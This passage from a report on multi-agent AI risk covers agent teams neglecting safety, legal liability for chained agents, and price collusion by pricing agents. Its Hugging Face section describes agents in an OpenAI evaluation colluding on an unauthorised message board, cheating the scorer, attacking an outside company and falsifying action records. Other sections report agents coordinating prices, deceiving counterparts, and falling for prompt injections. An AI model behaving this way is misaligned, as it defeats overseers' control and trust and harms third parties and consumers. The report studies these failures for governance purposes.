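More capable models did worse in teams on this task, but that pattern did not hold in a second experiment, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. The Mythos Preview team scored only 3 points below the single agent, while the other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points below. A company therefore cannot infer how a team will behave on a task from tests of one agent, or from the team's good behaviour on a different task.

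To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' records. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed sepsis cases and, when they did discover this, less likely to try to fix it. Agents often kept to their own module and ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, only 4 points of that difference remained.

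This is good but not conclusive evidence that diffusion of responsibility was a large part of the problem with the sepsis program. The researchers did not randomly assign teams to test or not, so teams that tested may also have been more careful in other ways. In the news experiment, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the difference for only one model.

The researchers had agents review one another's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems, and in other runs gave them a group chat. Neither reliably brought teams back to the single agent's standard. Teams did best when the project manager wrote a safety specification and one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system, with power to change anybody's work. On the sepsis task, teams with both scored 32 points above ordinary teams. A similar arrangement also worked best when teams built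 on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients.

The study covers only Anthropic's models, and two of its four authors work there. Its tasks also forced a choice between safety and money, so the differences may be smaller where both are possible. The result should still interest a hotel group that splits refunds among three agents, where one reads the policy, one checks for fraud and one pays. Each agent could do its part properly without anyone checking that the guest received the money.

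The hotel group could appoint a safety lead because it runs all three agents, but companies whose agents meet on the open web cannot easily do the same. The lead in the experiment could rewrite any programmer's code, and no airline would give a hotel's agent that power over the airline's agent. The nearest equivalent is a platform that can check the finished transaction and cancel it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

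The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 started inside a single company, OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking ability with each agent in its own isolated environment. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

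Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. Some ended their attempts early so that the others could learn from the result. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of the cheating. The reason they gave most often was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

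The break-in fits Hammond and colleagues' description of collusion, because the agents cooperated against the wishes of the people running them. Many of the agents also shared an error. They had already found a way to obtain the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious. Much of what followed, apparently including the attack, was an attempt to solve this nonexistent problem. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model, which may have made a shared error more likely.

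Under Reid and colleagues' scheme, all the agents had a single governor, which is supposed to be the easiest case. OpenAI had the authority to inspect and stop them all. But it had set them up as separate agents, and they became a multi-agent system only when they found a way to communicate. An organisation chart or a list of approved connections would have shown 1,200 unconnected agents. The company that was harmed also had no say in the test.

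The remedy from *Aligning AI Teams* might not have helped, because agents in the sepsis experiment did too little beyond their assigned tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents went far beyond theirs. A safety lead built on the same model might also have joined in. For this kind of failure, controls outside the agents look more promising, such as a network that cannot carry their messages and an alarm for when separate agents start to behave alike.

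Greenblatt's account also gives courts reason to be cautious about settling disputes with a log that the agent under suspicion helped to write. In more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified the record of an action's result. The examples the investigators saw were tests and easy to spot, and they found no case from that week in which an agent had altered the original transcripts. Agents also rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

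OpenAI and METR agreed to limit the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its plans to prevent a repetition. Nearly all the data came from one week, although OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. METR took no payment for the work. OpenAI chose to allow an unusual degree of access, but a company with more to hide could have refused.

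### How a court might divide responsibility

Hugging Face knows whose agents attacked it, but responsibility is harder to trace when agents from several companies contribute to a loss. Suppose the traveller's booking agent, from company A, passes the request to a search agent from company B, which calls a payment agent from company C. The $300 limit is lost in one of these handoffs, and the traveller pays $450 too much.

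Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that three legal doctrines fit this situation badly. Product liability rules for component makers assume that somebody chose the components in advance, but here company A's agent may have picked company B's agent while running. An employer's liability for its workers depends on who authorised the work, and nobody at company A authorised this particular handoff. The law on joint wrongdoers could cover all three companies, but a court needs to know what each contributed. California's AB 316 prevents each company from blaming the AI's autonomy, but doesn't specify how they should share the loss.

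The student's post somewhat overstates the difficulty for the traveller, who has a contract with company A. A company that promises a service generally remains responsible for it when it subcontracts part of the work. If company A promised to respect the price limit, the traveller can claim the whole $450 from it without knowing that companies B and C exist. Company A can then try to recover the money from them.

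The three doctrines matter more to people who have no contract with anyone in the chain. Suppose the same agents, through a combination of errors, send a stranger's medical details to a hotel, and a court values the harm at $10,000. It finds company A 50% responsible, B 30% and C 20%, but B is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, which English law applies to a single harm with several causes, the stranger can collect the full $10,000 from A or C. If each company owes only its own share, as in many American states, the stranger gets $7,000.

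Courts have sometimes helped claimants who could not identify the wrongdoer. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit a companion. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. A judge could apply the same reasoning to companies A, B and C. But both hunters were in court and had been careless, while the stranger may not know which companies' agents took part, and perhaps only one of them made a mistake.

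Some losses are also nobody's fault. Suppose three hotels have 100 rooms each, and 100 travellers each use an agent that reserves a refundable room at all three so the traveller can choose later. The hotels are full and turn other guests away. The night before arrival, every agent cancels two of its three bookings, as the terms allow, and the hotels are left with 200 empty rooms. Each agent served its user well and broke no rule. A court could not divide responsibility for the loss, because no company did anything wrong.

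### Whether the law should require traceability

Srinivasan proposes that legislators act before such cases reach the courts. Companies would have to log every handoff between agents, including which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Every agent would carry a standard identity that leads back to its developer. The law would also state how to divide liability when agents from several companies combine without a person's approval. It could presume, for example, that the developer of the agent that organised the task is primarily responsible.

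In the traveller's case, if handoff logs showed that company B's agent had dropped the price limit, company B would owe company A the $450. Much of the technology exists. Common protocols already define how agents exchange messages, and OpenTelemetry has published a standard format for recording what agents do. Srinivasan points out that nothing yet obliges companies to use it.

Recording every exchange would be expensive. A single booking might involve hundreds of messages, most of them trivial, and the logs would fill with personal details that companies must not collect without need under data protection law. It would be more sensible to require a record only when one company's agent passes another company's agent an instruction to spend money, make a commitment or disclose personal data. That would cover the lost price limit and the stranger's medical details, but not the search for hotels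 with a pool.

Software outside the agents' control should record each handoff on both sides, so that a court can compare the two records. This would not work with an anonymous agent on the open web, because its owner would ignore the rule. But a legislature could make companies that choose to deal with anonymous agents responsible for what those agents do, which would give the companies a reason to require agents to identify themselves.

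Of the three recommendations, a clear rule on who pays first might help injured people most, since they could use it without reading any logs. Applying the presumption to the provider would be better than applying it to the developer of its model, because the provider decides which outside agents its own agents may use. However, providers might then deal only with large, well-insured partners, and small companies with good agents would lose business.

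Legislators could also enforce the logging duty without a new regulator. The EU's Product Liability Directive already allows a court to presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence. Under a similar rule, a court could presume that the error arose at whichever company failed to produce its record of a handoff. Company B would then have to keep good logs, whether or not anyone inspected them, to protect itself from companies A and C.

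Better records would not help the three hotels with 200 empty rooms, because all 300 bookings and 200 cancellations were permitted. The hotels could solve the problem themselves by charging a small deposit, but the first to do so might lose guests to the other two.

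## Agents that negotiate and set prices

A hotel that raises its rates when its rivals don't may lose guests to them, and travellers benefit from that pressure. In experiments, AI agents that set prices for competing sellers have often kept those prices well above the competitive level without any agreement. Competition law may not cover this, because it mainly prohibits agreements and similar contacts between rivals. Sellers can also exploit weaknesses in agents that buy and bargain for users.

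### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two hotels on the same New York street each make a profit of $10,000 a night when they compete hard. If both charge what a single owner of both hotels would, each makes $15,000. If one then undercuts the other, it takes many of the other's guests and makes $20,000 that night.

Suppose one hotel cuts its rate and its rival cuts its own the next day. If both then make only $10,000 a night for three nights before rates recover, the hotel that cut first makes $50,000 over the four nights, when it could have made $60,000 by leaving its rate alone. Each hotel can work this out from the other's published rates, so both may keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

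It works better when rivals respond quickly. If the second hotel checked rates only once a week, the first could make an extra $5,000 a night for seven nights, or $35,000, before the second responded. An agent that checks every hour removes most of that gain.

Economists measure the outcome with a collusion index:

collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

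Together the two hotels would make $20,000 a night under competition and $30,000 under a single owner. If they actually make $27,000, the index is (27 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.7. A value of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. A high value does not prove collusion, since sellers may also keep prices high because they have not yet discovered that a cut would raise their profits. Researchers therefore often force one seller to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates.

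Calvano and colleagues did this in 2020 with Q-learning, an older kind of AI that estimates by trial and error how much each price will earn in the long run. Two competing programs typically reached an index between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take centuries at one price change a day. Many economists doubted that it would happen in a real market.

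### Pricing agents built on language models

Language models remove that obstacle because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing firms its own pricing agent. After every round, each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to maximise long-term profit and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars. The agents could not exchange messages, yet they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

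Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, the firms earned close to monopoly profits. When they mentioned instead that a lower price could sell more, prices were lower, though still above the competitive level. To find out why, the researchers stopped some runs and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which shows that the reasoning influenced the price. In an August 2026 version of the paper, the main result also holds for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those in the first experiments.

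How a company connects the model to the market may matter as much as the instructions it gives the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a market in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Textbook theory predicts prices close to cost in such a market, even with only two sellers, and most older pricing programs eventually charge such prices.

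In one set-up, the agents saw the full history of both sellers' prices before choosing a single price each round, and they kept prices high. In another, the agents saw only a summary of their own past profits and revised their pricing plan every 25 rounds, and their prices fell towards the competitive level. When Bichler and colleagues mixed set-ups, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other repeatedly sold just below it. Prices moved constantly, but both sellers could stay above cost. A regulator who looked only for identical, stable prices would miss this pattern.

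More sellers make tacit collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran ten trials for each market size, all with the same open-weight DeepSeek model. Two sellers needed 195 rounds on average to reach sustained collusion, three needed 208 and four needed 542. With five sellers, no trial reached it within 1,000 rounds.

Communication makes it easier for agents to coordinate prices. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulations in which agents for three sellers could message one another, and nothing in their instructions suggested that they should cooperate. In one run, an agent tried a higher price and the others followed, step by step. In another, the agents agreed to fix prices from the start. The safety-testing company Andon Labs found similar behaviour in February 2026, when it had Claude Opus 4.6 run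 a simulated vending-machine business. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the agent proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market instead of fixing prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers that offered several products divided the market between them so that each could specialise. Two hotels might do the same if one pursued business travellers and the other families. Outsiders would find this harder to recognise as collusion because it could also be an ordinary commercial choice.

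### Agents that buy and bargain for users

Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search tool found the right businesses, but did much worse when they had to choose among many options. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received. A fast reply gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as a better offer did.

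If the traveller's booking agent had this bias, a hotel that answered in one second at $300 could beat one that answered in five seconds at $250. Hotels would then have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of lower rates.

The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents with invented awards, false claims of popularity and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt, while GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models sent all their payments to the manipulative seller under some prompt injections. Those models are now well over a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. The variation between models remains a problem for users, who cannot easily tell whether their own agent resists manipulation.

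A seller can also gain from changes that involve no deception. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had agents shop on a mock website and varied each product's price, rating, label and position on the page. The agents favoured certain positions, which differed between models. Minor rewrites of a product description sometimes substantially increased a seller's share of purchases. A law against misleading statements would not cover a truthful description tailored to one model's preferences.

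Buyers' agents can also deceive sellers, since they make claims too. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) brings together earlier studies in which agents misled their counterparts when honesty would have left them worse off. Most of that research either diagnoses the behaviour or tries to change the model. The paper proposes that marketplaces use reputation penalties to make dishonesty unprofitable, which a platform can do without access to anyone's model.

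Bargaining also raises a question of fairness. In 2026 Anthropic ran an experiment called Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of its employees, who each had a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. In parallel research trials, some employees were represented by a weaker model. They got worse deals than those with the stronger model but did not seem to notice the disadvantage.

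If a weaker agent paid 2% more for a $900 hotel booking, its user would lose $18. Nobody would sue over that, and no contract or consumer rule requires an agent to bargain as well as the best one available. Over a million such bookings, users would lose $18 million, mostly to companies that could afford better models. People also differ in how well they bargain, so it is fairer to compare the price an agent gets with what the same user would have paid without one. Someone who hates haggling may be better off even with the weaker model.

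### Separate agents or one shared agent

Users can do badly even when nobody tries to exploit them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator acting for everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent. It tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios where people shared something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group booking.

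In the lodging scenarios, several travellers booked one place together and had to split its price. One of them made a request, such as paying more than an equal share so the others could pay less. Across these and similar scenarios, including group food orders, the coordinator carried out the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The gap was also wide when agents acting for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator and 7% for teams that could not communicate. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking. This usually went with a better result for the group, but a person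 whose job was cancelled would still lose out.

Better instructions closed the gap between separate agents and a coordinator in some settings. In the clinic scenarios, agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to offer alternatives to a same-day visit, to use information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Separate agents therefore need not do worse than a coordinator, but they must all follow shared rules, which a clinic or booking platform can write for the agents it admits.

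A coordinator also has to know everything its users want, and some people will not want one company to have all that information. A shared agent creates a legal problem when its users are competitors. Rival hotels that let one agent set all their rates would probably be running a cartel, whereas friends who rent a house together may let one agent decide what each of them pays.

### Why competition law looks for contact between rivals

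In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and the UK's Competition Act uses the same terms. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. It occurs when companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, usually after some contact such as telling each other their planned prices.

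None of these laws forbids a company from watching its rivals and responding. A hotel that cuts its rate because the hotel opposite did is competing, and it is equally free not to cut first. To prohibit that decision, courts would have to tell the hotel to ignore public information or accept lower profits than it could earn, and they would need a way to work out the correct rate. For these reasons, tacit collusion between human managers has been mostly lawful. Agents could spread it to markets where people were too slow or too inconsistent to sustain it.

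Software affects the legal result mainly through the contact it creates.

| How two hotels' prices come to move together | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| The managers agree not to undercut each other and use software to carry out the agreement | Illegal in the US, the EU and the UK |
| Both hotels give confidential rates to one pricing company, which uses them to advise both | Often illegal, depending on what the hotels knew and accepted |
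| One hotel's agent proposes a minimum rate and the other's agent accepts | Probably illegal if a court treats the messages as the hotels' own |
| Each agent watches public rates and finds that undercutting does not pay | Probably lawful, though the UK can still order changes to the market |

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) illustrates the first, familiar case with a 2016 decision about two companies that sold posters on Amazon. The companies had agreed not to undercut each other and used pricing software to keep to the agreement.

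In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which travel agencies in Lithuania used the same online booking software. The software's operator sent them a message about limiting discounts to 3% and then changed the software accordingly. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined in unless it had distanced itself, for example by objecting. This rule depends on someone at the agency having known about the message. If an AI agent received such a message and adjusted prices without telling anyone, a court would first have to decide whether the agent's knowledge counts as the company's, the same difficulty that *Quoine* left for contract law.

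Another judgment from the same year, *VM Remonts*, offers a way around this by allowing authorities to hold a company liable for an outside contractor's collusion if the company could reasonably have foreseen it and was prepared to accept the risk. Given the experiments with pricing agents, a hotel that rents one and lets it exchange messages with rivals' agents would find it hard to argue that collusion was unforeseeable. In the United States, the FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if the rival never accepts.

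US courts have been reluctant to infer a conspiracy from the use of the same software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), guests alleged that Las Vegas hotels had used one company's pricing products to inflate room rates. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the guests. By then, they no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed with one another, and they did not allege that the software shared confidential information between hotels.

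In the UK, the CMA can also open a market investigation and impose remedies for coordination without establishing whether the companies reached an understanding. Of the powers in the three systems, this one comes closest to dealing with agents that merely learn from public prices. Market investigations are slow and their remedies address future conduct, so they would not usually compensate guests who had already overpaid. According to *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the CMA has signalled tougher scrutiny of pricing algorithms and of the outside data tools that companies use with them.

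Regulators often stress that companies remain accountable for their agents. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that the country's Commerce Commission issued guidance on 18 November 2026 applying this principle to automated pricing, including software from an outside supplier. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, similarly said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But accountability matters only if the conduct would have been illegal for a person, and matching a rival's public price is usually legal.

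Consumer law does not fill the gap. The CMA's guidance on AI agents requires advertised prices to be accurate and include unavoidable charges, and price reductions to be genuine, but a hotel can meet these requirements and still charge too much. The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October did not change the test for collusion.

### How far simulated markets predict real ones

The experiments leave out much of what makes collusion difficult. Most have two sellers, stable demand and agents that nobody overrules. A New York hotel has hundreds of competitors, its demand changes with conferences and snowstorms, and its managers can intervene. Five identical agents failed to collude in 1,000 rounds, which suggests that such a market is fairly safe, and the CMA notes that greater diversity among agents reduces the risk further. But many local markets, such as petrol in small towns and flights on minor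 routes, have only two or three sellers.

Evidence from real markets comes mostly from older pricing software. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after automated pricing became widely available there in 2017. Stations that appeared to adopt it increased their margins, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted it. This pattern is consistent with the software weakening competition, since a program that merely estimated demand better should have helped a lone station too. The researchers inferred which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices, so the finding is strong but indirect.

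Musolff studied sellers on Amazon and found that some pricing programs regularly raised their prices after a round of cuts to get competitors to raise theirs. This pattern resembles the moving prices in Bichler and colleagues' simulated mixed markets, which makes the simulation more believable.

There is evidence that companies use language models to set prices, but not yet that this causes harm. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite Adams and colleagues, who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups rose faster at companies that adopted AI pricing. But those companies may already have been more successful, or may have become better at judging what customers would pay. The simulations are good evidence that language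 models can keep prices high in small markets, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

The same is true of buying agents. Project Deal involved real goods, but the participants were colleagues trading small items, with little reason to cheat. A seller on the open web who gains from every manipulated booking will try harder to cheat.

### Comparing the remedies

Competition authorities could monitor prices and profits for signs of collusion. The CMA already screens markets for collusion and pays up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones. But the collusion index depends on the profit firms would make under competition, which nobody observes. If the two New York hotels would make $24,000 a night under competition instead of $20,000, their index falls from 0.7 to (27 − 24) / (30 − 24) = 0.5. A busy festival could also raise profits as much as collusion.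 Monitoring is a sensible way to choose which markets to investigate, but it is too uncertain to be a basis for fines.

Testing before use could catch some agents earlier. A hotel could run its agent against a copy of itself and against other pricing programs, then make one of these rivals cut its price and see how the agent responds. The CMA suggests testing how an agent responds to different wordings and adding explicit instructions not to collude. Bichler and colleagues show that the same kind of model competed or kept prices high depending on what information it received and how often it acted, so a test would have to cover the whole system, not just the model and prompt. It could not include every rival the agent will meet, and legislators would have to decide what counts as failure when a human manager could lawfully behave the same way.

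Limits on shared pricing software are easier to write and enforce. In 2025 RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords, agreed in a proposed settlement with the Justice Department not to use competitors' confidential data when it generates recommendations. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least a year old. California has also amended its competition law to cover pricing algorithms that several companies use, effective January 2026. A rule against pooling confidential data should come first because it places little burden on honest hotels, which can still use their own records and public rates. Other measures are also needed, because the rule does not cover separate agents that learn from those public rates.

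Duties of loyalty protect the person or business an agent acts for. A pricing agent that keeps its hotel's rates high is serving the hotel well, so a stricter duty to the hotel would not help guests. For buying agents, the duty in Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would forbid providers from steering users towards sellers that pay them. *AI and consumer markets*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the CMA has the same concern about steering. In its consumer guidance, the CMA already expects a comparison service that uses an agent to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers.

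An agent that takes the first offer without comparing others may get its user a poor deal, even if it has no conflict of interest. Its provider could require it to collect several offers before it pays. A booking platform could also hold all offers for half a minute and then show them in random order, so that a hotel would gain nothing from replying in one second instead of five. But a platform that charges hotels for a prominent position would lose money by randomizing the order, so it might not do so unless the law required it.
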